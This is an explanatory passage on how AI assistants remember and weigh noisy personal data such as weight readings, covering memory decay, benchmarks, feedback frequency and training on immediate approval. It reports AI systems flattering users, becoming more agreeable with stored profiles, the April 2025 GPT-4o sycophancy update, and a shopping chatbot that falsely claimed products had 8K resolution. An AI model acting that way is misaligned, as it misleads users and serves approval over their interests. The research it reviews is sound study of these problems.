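Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour since the system last retrieved the memory. A language model rates importance from 1 to 10, and relevance measures how similar the memory is to the current situation. The program rescales each part to run from 0 to 1, then adds them. The rule allows a different weight for each part. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), however, the released code sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memory systems still use the scheme.

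Before rescaling, a memory unused for a week keeps 0.995¹⁶⁸, or 43%, of its recency score. After 30 days it keeps 3%. The man's nine readings are about equally important and relevant, so recency determines which ones the model gets. If the system hasn't used any of the readings since storing them and retrieves five, the model gets 83.4, 82.1, 82.4, 82.6 and 82.9, most recent first. If it retrieves two, the model gets only the rise from 82.1 to 83.4.

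The decay is also faster than the right gain implies. For someone who weighs himself once a week, that gain is 0.28, so last week's reading should have 72% of the weight of today's. An hourly decay factor of 0.998 would roughly achieve this.

This scheme measures recency by the time since a memory was last used, not by its age. An outdated fact that the system retrieves every day still counts as recent, while an unused weight measurement from last month ranks lower over time. The scheme can therefore cause recency bias in some cases and preserve old information in others.

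There are good reasons to let memories decay to some degree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that preferences change and that the newer of two conflicting facts is usually true. It recommends fast decay for customer service and slow decay for medical facts. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) halves a memory's importance about every 29 days, so 85% remains after a week and 49% after 30 days.

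Neither slower decay nor search by similarity alone guarantees a complete series. In Spencer's test, the success rate of similarity search on questions about the earliest weeks fell from 89% to 70% because similar newer records displaced the old ones in the results. To assess a trend, the system should select records by type and date, for example all weighings from the past eight weeks.

### What the benchmarks reward

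Developers choose between memory designs partly by their benchmark scores, so it matters whether the benchmarks test for trends or only for the newest value. Two of the most widely used benchmarks are LongMemEval and LoCoMo. LongMemEval has a category for updated facts, where the system must give the corrected value rather than the old one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% of LongMemEval's questions and 94% of LoCoMo's need evidence from at most two earlier sessions, which is too few to show an eight-week trend.

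Several newer benchmarks also focus on the current value. Xie and colleagues state that *DynamicMem* rewards a system "only when it overwrites superseded values", though its questions about habits require evidence from many repeated actions. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) updates a value repeatedly and treats the latest version as correct.

Uddin and colleagues go further and deduct points when a reply uses outdated or deleted information. In their benchmark, Memora, each question has a list of facts that the reply must include and another of facts that it must leave out:

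score = share included − λ × share of forbidden facts used

Here λ is the number of forbidden facts divided by the total number on both lists, and the score can't fall below zero. With three required facts and one forbidden one, a reply that contains all four scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This penalty is sensible when a reply recommends a film by a director the user has grown tired of. But if a tester put last week's weight on the forbidden list, a reply that mentioned that weight while correctly explaining the trend would lose points.

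Memora also contains questions that require adding up many entries, such as how much of a monthly budget remains. All the systems did worst on these, and with three months of history, the best system scored 11 out of 100. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 of these errors and found that the system had failed to retrieve some of the entries every time. It then tended to give a vague answer such as "within budget" instead of an amount.

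A few other tests cover more than the newest value. *MedMemoryBench* includes questions about a patient's latest state and about how it developed, but combines both in one score, so a high score doesn't prove that a system can follow a trend. *MedCache* gives a separate score for questions that span several dates. *MobileMem* (2026), which covers about a year of phone use, includes a request to review the past six months of work. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks in which a later observation replaces an earlier one from those in which repeated observations strengthen a memory. A slow process needs a third kind of update, in which a new weighing shifts the estimate by a certain amount.

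None of these benchmarks appears to measure how far one noisy reading after a long trend moves the answer. A developer could add such a test by asking for the man's scale reading today (83.4 kg), his underlying weight (between 82.1 and 82.5 kg) and how fast he is losing weight (about a quarter of a kilo a week). If the memory store overwrites old readings, the assistant can answer only the first question.

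### Stored profiles and agreeableness

Memory can also affect how readily a model agrees with the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of chats from 38 people, about 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They measured how often the advice failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking, and compared replies with no history, with the full conversation, and with a short profile that a model had drawn from that conversation.

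The profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. Llama 4 Scout didn't change significantly with the profile but became 25% more agreeable with the full conversation. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either, so the effect isn't inevitable, and newer models may behave differently.

Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. For Llama 4 Scout, the increase was 15%. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Tests of a profile should therefore compare it with unrelated text of the same length.

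The study didn't cover questions about weight, but a profile that describes the man as proud of his diet and easily discouraged could lead a model to reassure him when his weight is rising. Those traits don't show whether he is still losing weight, so a developer could have the model judge the trend from the readings alone and use the profile only to word the reply. Another possible remedy, listed in Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, is to give users more control over how models use personal context.

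### Cost, privacy and the right to be forgotten

Long histories cost money to process. In the test by Chan and colleagues, a question took about 29,700 tokens of input with the full transcript, 3,900 with Zep and 1,600 with Mem0. But Wang and colleagues found that most memory systems used more tokens to build their memory than to answer questions, and that building some of these memories took more than five times as long as preparing a simple text search. For numerical readings, cost is seldom a good reason to discard history. A year of daily weighings, with dates, takes only a few thousand tokens, and 52 weekly averages take a few hundred.

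Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what the model sees. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) notes that supplying the full history at every turn helps recall but adds irrelevant material and may expose identifiable health data, while withholding it loses the continuity that long-term care needs. A computed estimate eases this trade-off because the model needs only a few numbers and the readings stay in the database. The company could delete old readings and keep only the current estimate, its uncertainty and the slope, but then nobody could remove a typing error or recalculate the trend with a better method.

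In the European Union, data protection law gives people the right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. Deleting one entry is often not enough, because the designs leave copies elsewhere. If the man deletes the 83.4 kg reading, it may survive in a summary or in the text of the next entry, where Spencer's better-performing design puts previous values. A stored estimate also reflects the deleted reading until the code recalculates it from the remaining ones, which returns that morning's estimate to 81.9 kg. Gradual forgetting is also different from deletion. Its last stage in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* is a marker that a memory once existed, and even that may reveal too much in a health record.

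A developer also can't rely on the model to ignore information the user has withdrawn. About a fifth of the memory operations in Memora are deletions, and memory systems' average penalty for using outdated or deleted information was more than 50% higher with three-month histories than with one-week histories. The system has to remove withdrawn information from storage and from everything derived from it.

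Deletion can also distort a trend. If the man removes every high reading, the rest will show a faster loss than he has achieved. The assistant should still delete the readings he wants removed, but the code can report how many days the estimate is based on, so that a trend from three weighings doesn't look as reliable as one from thirty.

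## How often to give feedback and when to change the plan

Even with a complete history and a sound estimate, an assistant can do harm through how often it comments on someone's progress and when it changes the plan. If it compares results frequently, some comparisons will look bad even when the plan is working, and reacting to them can destabilize a steady process.

### Bad news from a diet that works

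Suppose a woman is losing 0.5 kg a week, and the noise in her weighings has a standard deviation of 0.8 kg. The difference between two weighings includes the noise of both, so its standard deviation is 0.8 × √2, or 1.13 kg. She loses only 0.07 kg a day, so a weighing will be higher than the previous day's about 47% of the time. It will be higher than one a week earlier 33% of the time, and higher than one four weeks earlier only 4% of the time.

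If she weighs herself every morning for four weeks, she can expect to see a rise on about 13 of the 28 days, even though nothing is wrong. If she compares weekly averages instead of single weighings a week apart, the chance of a false rise falls from 33% to 12%, assuming the noise on one day is unrelated to the noise on the next.

### How corrections add to the swings

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to show that reacting to every deviation can make results more variable. Someone drops marbles through the funnel onto a table, aiming at a mark, and the marbles scatter around it. If she moves the funnel after each drop to offset the last miss, the marbles scatter more widely than if she leaves it in place, because each drop is now shifted by the previous miss in addition to its own random error.

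The size of the effect depends on the share of each deviation that she corrects, *g*. After each drop, the funnel keeps 1 − *g* of its old position error and gains *g* times the newest miss. If single misses have variance σ², the variance V of the funnel's position settles where

V = (1 − g)² V + g² σ²

which gives V = gσ² / (2 − g). Adding the variance of the miss itself makes the total 2/(2 − *g*) times the original. Correcting half of each deviation raises the variance by a third, and correcting all of it doubles the variance.

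Unlike the funnel in this demonstration, body weight and portfolios drift on their own, so they need some correction. If corrections took effect immediately and required no money or effort, the best share of each deviation to correct would equal the gain, which is 12% for the person who weighs themselves daily.

### Why delayed effects make it worse

Nobody can correct their weight overnight, so a correction may take effect late. The next table shows the funnel's variance, as a multiple of the original, when each correction takes effect by the next reading and when it takes effect one reading late.

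| Share of each deviation corrected | Correction in time | Correction one reading late |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 |
| 100% | 2.00 | grows without limit |

With full correction and this delay, a single error keeps recurring. An error of 1 kg is still there at the second reading because the first correction hasn't arrived, so the person corrects it again. The error then repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. If corrections arrive three readings late, the swings grow whenever the person corrects more than about 45% of each deviation. The delay hardly affects small corrections.

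A diet has this kind of delay. At 9,500 kcal per kilogram of fat, eating 300 kcal less a day removes about 0.2 kg in a week, far too little to see in two single weighings. Suppose an assistant cuts 300 kcal a day whenever a weekly weighing is higher than the last. On a diet that works, one comparison in three will trigger a cut, and the next weighing will come before anyone can tell what the cut did. Two unlucky weeks would take 600 kcal a day from someone who needed no change. Weeks later she would be losing weight too fast, and the assistant would have to undo the cuts.

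The early effect of a training plan may be the opposite of its later one. A runner who adds hard sessions may be slower for a while because she is tired, then faster a month later. An assistant that judged the plan by this week's times would drop the hard sessions before they helped, just as it would reject mixed practice for a student whose scores dip at first.

### What frequent checking does to investors

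Economists have studied frequent evaluation mostly in investing. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, asked why anyone holds bonds when US stocks had returned about 7% a year after inflation since 1926 and treasury bills less than 1%. They argued that people hold bonds because they feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain (loss aversion) and check their investments often.

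A bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100 shows how loss aversion and frequent evaluation combine. For someone who feels losses 2.5 times as strongly as gains, one bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so she refuses. If she judges two bets together, she has a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The pair is worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so she accepts, provided she doesn't have to watch each bet.

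The same thing happens with stocks. In one of Benartzi and Thaler's examples, an investment returns 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. If returns are independent, an investor who checks every month will see a loss about 45% of the time, and one who checks every year a little over a third of the time. Benartzi and Thaler calculated that, given past returns, a typical loss-averse investor would be indifferent between stocks and bonds if she evaluated them about once a year. They distinguish this evaluation period from the planning horizon. Someone saving for a retirement 30 years away has an evaluation period of three months if she feels each gain or loss when her quarterly statement arrives. An assistant that comments on her balance every day could shorten that period to a day.

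This argument is inferred from market returns, so it can't prove how investors think. Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) tested it directly in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*. Participants divided money between a safer fund and a riskier one that resembled a stock index, and saw their returns at intervals that stood for a month, a year or five years. Those who got the most frequent feedback had the most information, but they took the least risk and earned the least. *Myopic Loss Aversion* describes a field experiment that found the same tendency in professional traders.

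The length of the period shown can affect people's choices even when they decide equally often. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia*, workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns than when they saw one-year returns. An assistant can therefore lengthen the evaluation period without hiding anything, by showing the longer record first. More risk isn't right for everyone, since a person who needs the money next year has good reason to care about a one-year loss.

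If gaining weight felt twice as bad as losing the same amount felt good, the woman whose diet is working would find daily comparisons discouraging. On average, each one would feel like gaining about 0.35 kg, while a comparison with the week before would feel like losing about 0.26 kg. This is only an extrapolation from money to weight, but there is direct evidence that a rise on the scale upsets people.

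### How people react to a rise on the scale

Hagerman, Onu and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological and behavioral responses to daily weight gain during behavioral weight loss*, followed 50 women for five days in the ninth month of a weight-loss programme. The women had lost 10.1% of their weight on average, yet 45.2% of their weigh-ins showed a gain. On those days they reported a worse mood, more guilt and shame, and less confidence. One woman was unhappy about gaining 2.5 pounds in two days, even though she pointed out, with sound arithmetic, that she had not eaten 8,750 calories more than she burned.

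Each extra point of guilt and shame on a ten-point scale also predicted 36% lower odds of the women recording any food that day and about six fewer minutes of exercise. A false alarm could therefore lead to a real setback, but the study was too small to test that whole chain, and Hagerman and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance. After a gain, women who were dissatisfied with their progress so far lost motivation, while satisfied women, if anything, became more motivated.

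Some weekly weight gains are real rather than random fluctuation. Hagerman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had regained weight in one week lost weight the next week only 5% of the time. If their weight had only been fluctuating randomly around a steady level, a loss would have followed about two thirds of the time. An assistant that dismissed every gain as fluctuation would not have helped these people.

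### Does more feedback help?

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis and the best-known review of feedback, combined 607 results from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 66% of those who got none. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, and whether the feedback was positive or negative didn't explain the difference. Because the review covers many kinds of feedback on many tasks, it doesn't identify an ideal frequency for feedback.

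Trials of self-weighing are closer to the case of a health assistant, and several of them count against simply giving people less information.

| Trial | What the feedback group did | Result compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Madigan, 183 adults, 3 months | Weighed themselves daily | 0.5 kg more lost, possibly by chance |
| Pacanowski, 162 adults, 1 year | Weighed themselves daily and saw a graph | 2.1 kg more lost |
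| Burke, 502 adults, 1 year | Received up to three messages a day | No difference |
| Doody, 1,607 adults, 26 weeks | Weighed and planned daily, reviewed weekly | 1.85 kg more lost |

The first trial, *A randomised controlled trial of the effectiveness of self-weighing* (Madigan, Jolly and colleagues, 2014), found no sign that daily weighing harmed mood on average. The researchers also told participants to work out a weekly average and compare it with their target. Only 21 of the 51 people who returned their record cards ever did so, so software should do this calculation for them.

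*Frequent Self-Weighing and Visual Feedback for Weight Loss in Overweight Adults* (Pacanowski and Levitsky, 2015) tested a website that graphed participants' weight. The first group to use it kept the weight off in the second year, but the benefit appeared mainly in men, and some participants may have tried harder because they knew researchers were watching.

*The Effect of Tailored, Daily, Smartphone Feedback to Lifestyle Self-Monitoring* (Burke, Sereika and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing an assistant that comments more often. All participants were supposed to weigh themselves daily and record their food and exercise. Half also got tailored messages, mostly about food and exercise, with a comment on weight once a week. After a year, the message group had lost 2.12% of its weight and the other group 2.39%. The typical participant opened 42% of the messages. People who opened more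 of them lost more weight, but they may simply have been more committed.

The largest trial, *The effectiveness and safety of a mobile application-based self-regulation intervention* (Doody, Wren and colleagues, 2025), tested an app called ARTEMIS. Participants weighed themselves every day and chose one small action, such as a change to their meals. Once a week, the app showed their progress as a straight line fitted to the daily weights and asked which actions had helped. Symptoms of disordered eating fell further than in the control group, which received only advice to lose weight. But only 39% of participants reported their weight at 26 weeks, and the estimated benefit shrank under more cautious assumptions about the rest. The app also combined many elements, so the trial can't show how much the weekly line contributed.

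Observational studies look more favourable to frequent weighing. *Frequency of Self-Weighing and Weight Change* cites several that link it to greater weight loss. Part of that link probably arises because people who gain weight often stop weighing themselves.

Together, the trials suggest that an assistant should collect a weight reading every day, because more readings give a better estimate, but discuss the trend once a week and decide whether to change the plan about once a month. ARTEMIS let people try a new action every day during the first weeks, but its prompts followed the calendar and were not triggered by a high reading.

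### A rule fixed beforehand

The user and the assistant should agree in advance on what would count as failure, so that they don't react to the latest reading. If the target is to lose 0.5 kg a week, they could agree to change the plan if a line fitted to four weeks of daily weighings shows a loss of less than 0.25 kg a week.

With noise of 0.8 kg and random daily steps of 0.1 kg, this rule would have about a 10% chance of wrongly changing a plan that delivers the full 0.5 kg, and about the same chance of keeping a plan that does nothing. After only one week, the chance of each mistake would be about 40%. The rule also needs a review date because checking it every day would cause more false changes, as noise could cross the threshold on any of those days.

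Pacanowski and Levitsky's website set a target 1% below the user's current weight. It lowered the target by another 1% only after the user had reached it and held it for eight days, so a single low reading could not change the target.

Rules for other slow processes can follow the same pattern. An investor can check the share of their portfolio in stocks once a year and rebalance if it is more than five percentage points from the target. A student can move on once they pass a short quiz taken a week after practising. These thresholds are judgments, and a developer should test them on simulated histories before using them.

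### Replying to one new reading

When a user reports a new reading, the assistant can work through five steps:

1. Look for danger signs in the raw reading and in the message, using separate rules. A heart patient who has gained 2 kg in three days should call the clinic, whatever the trend. A user who has stopped eating to make up for a bad weighing also needs a different reply.
2. State the current estimate and how uncertain it is.
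3. Say whether the new reading changes that estimate, and by how much.
4. Keep or change the plan according to the agreed rule. An event such as an injury or a lost job justifies an early review.
5. Name the date of the next review and what would lead to a change then.

The woman who weighed 86 kg on a Friday and 87.1 kg ten days later could get this reply: "Your weight is probably 85.8 kg, give or take 0.9 kg. Today's reading is higher than I expected, so I've raised my estimate by half a kilo, but you still seem to be losing about 0.4 kg a week. Most of the jump is probably water. I'd keep the plan. If you weigh yourself daily, we can review it in four weeks and change it if you're losing less than 0.25 kg a week."

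The 0.9 kg margin assumes the same noise and daily steps as before. It is wide because she weighs herself only once a week, which is a good reason to suggest daily weighing. If daily numbers distress her, the scale can send them to the assistant without her seeing them.

### The user who wants a reaction today

She asked what to do now, so a review in four weeks may sound like a refusal. Some users turn to an assistant because a bare number worries them. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes a runner whose heart-rate variability score gave him "more stress than clarity", so he now asks Claude what his data mean for his training. But constant interpretation can also be a burden. In *J'ai laissé l'IA de mes objets connectés noter ma forme chaque matin*, Grumiaux (2026) writes that a daily AI fitness score nearly spoiled the day. Boxall wondered whether continuous data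 had made him "too aware of small, possibly inconsequential changes".

Hagerman and colleagues recommend support immediately after a weigh-in, because the reaction to it predicts behaviour on the same day. The assistant should therefore reply at once, but it can do so without changing the plan. It can explain any weight gain, acknowledge that it is discouraging, and suggest a step from the existing plan for today, such as recording lunch or taking the usual walk. Nobody has shown that such replies improve weight loss, and the result from Burke and colleagues is a reason not to expect much from extra messages alone.

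She may still want a new diet. If the present one leaves her hungry or doesn't fit her working hours, that is a sound reason to change it, regardless of Monday's weighing. If the weighing is her only reason, the assistant can tell her that the result doesn't support a change and leave the choice to her. If she goes ahead, it can suggest changing one thing and setting a new review date, so that the new plan gets a fair trial.

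A tester can check this behaviour by varying only the user's message, as in the earlier tests for agreement with the user. A calm message, an upset one and one demanding a new diet today should get replies that differ only in tone. Another test should combine four weeks of daily weighings that show no weight loss with a cheerful user who wants to carry on as before. On the review date, the assistant should tell that user that the plan isn't working.

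## Training on immediate approval and training on later outcomes

A language model can estimate someone's weight correctly and still give short-sighted advice, because training may reward it for pleasing people rather than helping them. Companies often train assistants on the judgments of people who have just read a reply and can't know what it will lead to.

### How ratings become behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each reply a score. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Reward models commonly use this rule:

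share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The woman whose scale showed 87.1 kg asked what to do. Reply A offers her a new diet. Reply B explains that most of the jump is probably water and suggests keeping the plan. If 65% of raters prefer A because it gives her something to do, the gap between the scores is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62.

Ideal tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), where β sets how strongly the developer penalizes changes to the original model. If the two replies were equally likely before tuning, the tuned assistant picks A over B 65% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.2, raters' mild preference for A leads it to pick A 96% of the time.

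Suppose she finds the stricter diet too hard and gives up after six weeks, having lost 3 kg, while the old plan would have taken off 6 kg in twelve weeks. The reward model never receives that information because the raters, even if they were careful and honest, judged too early. The assistant's estimate of her weight doesn't enter the calculation either, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't stop this training from favouring the new diet.

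Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that immediate judgment works well when a rater can tell at once whether an answer followed instructions, explained something clearly or contained working code. They criticize its use for advice about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where what people want to hear often differs from what helps them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

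OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a signal of this kind contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

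The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

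Before release, the update's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

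The episode shows that a model can pass such checks and still serve users badly. It doesn't show how much the buttons contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is an improvement, but it still doesn't measure whether people reached their goals, since someone can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that keeps excusing a failing diet.

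### The argument about alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against short-term signals. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a focus on people's immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They argue that ratings capture the benefits people notice at once, such as saved effort, comfort or confidence, but miss downsides that build up through repeated use.

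They look for such costs in thinking skills, relationships, emotional wellbeing, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives. For example, in a year-long study, cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. A specialist could have rated every AI answer as fast and useful while losing that expertise.

Training on later outcomes can also go wrong, as recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, show. Their developers first optimized for clicks and views, then turned to longer-term measures when they found that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests. Denton and colleagues point out that these measures mostly track whether people keep using the platform. A diet assistant trained on such a measure would score better with a user who checks in anxiously every day than with one who reaches her target weight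 and leaves.

The paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Denton and colleagues say training isn't the only cause of the harms they describe. Their review gives good reason to measure later effects, but it can't show how much harm a different reward would prevent.

### Flattery is not evidence of a misread trend

None of this evidence shows that a model gives the latest reading too much weight. OpenAI described flattering and impulsive replies but didn't report whether GPT-4o had become worse at making estimates from a series of readings. The harms in the Google paper are about what people gain and lose by using AI, not how models weigh old and new data.

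A developer can separate the two faults by measuring the same model's implied gain, and counting how often it recommends a new diet, before and after approval training. If the gain stays near the correct 0.12 while the recommendations become more frequent, the training has changed the advice but not the estimate. If the gain rises as well, the training has also made the model give recent evidence too much weight. This could happen, since Zhang, Yang and Wang found that small models discounted old evidence faster in versions trained to follow instructions. However, such training involves much more than approval ratings.

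### Feedback after simulated consequences

One way to make the reward less short-sighted is to ask for a rating only after the evaluator knows what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the consequences, which avoids both the wait and the ethical problem of letting real people suffer from bad advice. Their main experiment used an online shop:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of their features, which the customer can't see.
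2. The customer buys one product or none.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. A simulated evaluator compares two such episodes and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot's replies in the preferred episode more likely.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on ratings given before step 3. As that training went on, simulated customers became more satisfied while their purchases served them worse. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. The version trained with hindsight told the customer the truth.

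The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama 3 8B in ten shopping scenarios. Half got a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half got one trained with hindsight. Utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
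|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. That chatbot's initial ratings had no detectable correlation with utility. It had the right information in its table, so its bad advice clearly came from training rather than missing data. But the training feedback came from a language model imitating customers, so the study doesn't show how much harm training on real people's ratings would do.

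Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the simulation is inaccurate. If the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false promises. This doesn't correct the simulator's own mistakes, however. An assistant trained with a simulator that overestimates the benefits of low-carbohydrate diets would still learn to recommend them.

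The length of the simulated period also matters for slow processes. Feedback after one week would reward the assistant for advising a user to abandon a plan that works for a low-carbohydrate diet, because the new diet causes early water loss. Feedback after twelve simulated weeks could favor the original plan instead, provided the simulation represents water, fat and the chance that the user gives up. A shop is an easier case, because a television either has the required resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

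### Rewards that look several turns ahead

Another method judges a reply by the rest of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, started from the observation that replies which each score well on their own need not add up to a useful conversation. For every candidate reply, they had GPT-4o mini play the user for a few more turns, scored each resulting conversation, and averaged the scores:

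reward of a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

A language model judged interactivity, and a length penalty discouraged conversations that took a long time to read and write. Training then favoured the replies with the highest average score.

The two methods can favor different replies. In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. A reward for immediate helpfulness gave a higher score to a reply that supplied code at once, even though the code was based on wrong assumptions. A reward that took the next two or three turns into account gave a much higher score to a reply that first asked what the user needed, because the user's answers led to code that worked.

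Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on writing, coding and mathematics. Their best versions achieved task scores that were on average 18.5% higher, in relative terms, than those of the same model instructed to ask more questions. The absolute gains were modest, with accuracy in mathematics rising from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%.

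On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, which may annoy users who want a quick answer.

Training on the next few turns could teach an assistant to ask the woman with the scale whether she had eaten a salty meal or weighed herself at a different time. It couldn't teach the assistant what happens to her weight, because two or three turns may take only five minutes. The reward also includes a judgment of how engaging the conversation is, so it still partly favours a pleasant exchange.

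### A proposal for an opt-in mode

In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues proposed that companies offer at least one widely available mode that they optimize and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in, and the ordinary assistant would remain available. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

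The mode would also monitor for longer-term patterns, such as repeated requests for reassurance. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but after several weeks of such answers the person may have put off looking honestly at the relationship.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three sources for a longer-term reward but didn't train a model on any of them. The one that needs the fewest resources is scoring each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict real outcomes.

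A more expensive option is to train a model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and to reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that the woman will lose 6 kg in twelve weeks. If a reply proposing a new diet lowers the prediction to 3 kg, that reply earns −3, while a reply that leaves the prediction at 6 kg earns 0. The rewards over a conversation add up to the last prediction minus the first, so an assistant can't collect extra reward by repeatedly raising and lowering the prediction. Someone still has to decide which outcome is worth pursuing.

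The most expensive source of feedback is comparing whole conversations by their later results, such as how much people regret what they did. This avoids scoring each reply, but the results take weeks or months to arrive.

### Objections to optimizing for later outcomes

Many people want help now, and they are entitled to it. A user who asks for tonight's dinner recipe hasn't asked for an assessment of her eating habits, and an assistant that gives one will seem intrusive or moralizing. Anderson and colleagues answer that their mode is optional and that immediate preference remains a reasonable objective for tasks such as coding and summarizing. That is a good answer for people who choose the mode, but everyone else, including people who would benefit most from honest advice, still gets an assistant trained on immediate preference.

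Giving people a choice also reduces the danger of paternalism but doesn't remove it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and menu design can still steer people, and they want auditors to examine these too.

People also disagree about what wellbeing is. Denton and colleagues note that standards vary between people and cultures, and that what is good for one person can be bad for others. They want developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period and by which values. A goal the user has set, such as losing 5 kg by summer, makes this easier. But the user may also care about eating with their family, and for someone with an eating disorder the goal itself may be harmful.

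Learning about outcomes requires following people for months, which could turn an assistant into a surveillance tool. Anderson and colleagues recommend voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. But voluntary answers may be biased. If people whose diets fail stop replying, the assistant will learn mainly from the diets that worked.

The hardest technical problem is tracing an outcome to one reply, since a user's weight after three months also depends on her job, her health and dozens of other conversations. Suppose one reply changes average weight loss by 0.1 kg, and losses vary between people with a standard deviation of 5 kg. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a randomized comparison would need about 39,000 people for each version of the reply. If a retrained assistant changed the average loss by 1 kg, about 400 people per version would be enough. Testing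 whether a whole assistant helps is therefore much easier than producing a reliable reward for each reply.

Some people would leave training alone and change the product, for example by adding fixed review dates and a separate program that calculates the trend. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will continue to counteract such measures. They offer no experiment to support this, and OpenAI says that changing GPT-4o's instructions quickly reduced much of the harm. But the company then withdrew the model, which suggests that it didn't think instructions were enough.

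### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies have published guidelines that oppose short-sighted helpfulness. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's Claude models to give appropriate weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should avoid flattery, and should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get a different kind of help.

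Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism. Claude may voice concerns, but should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

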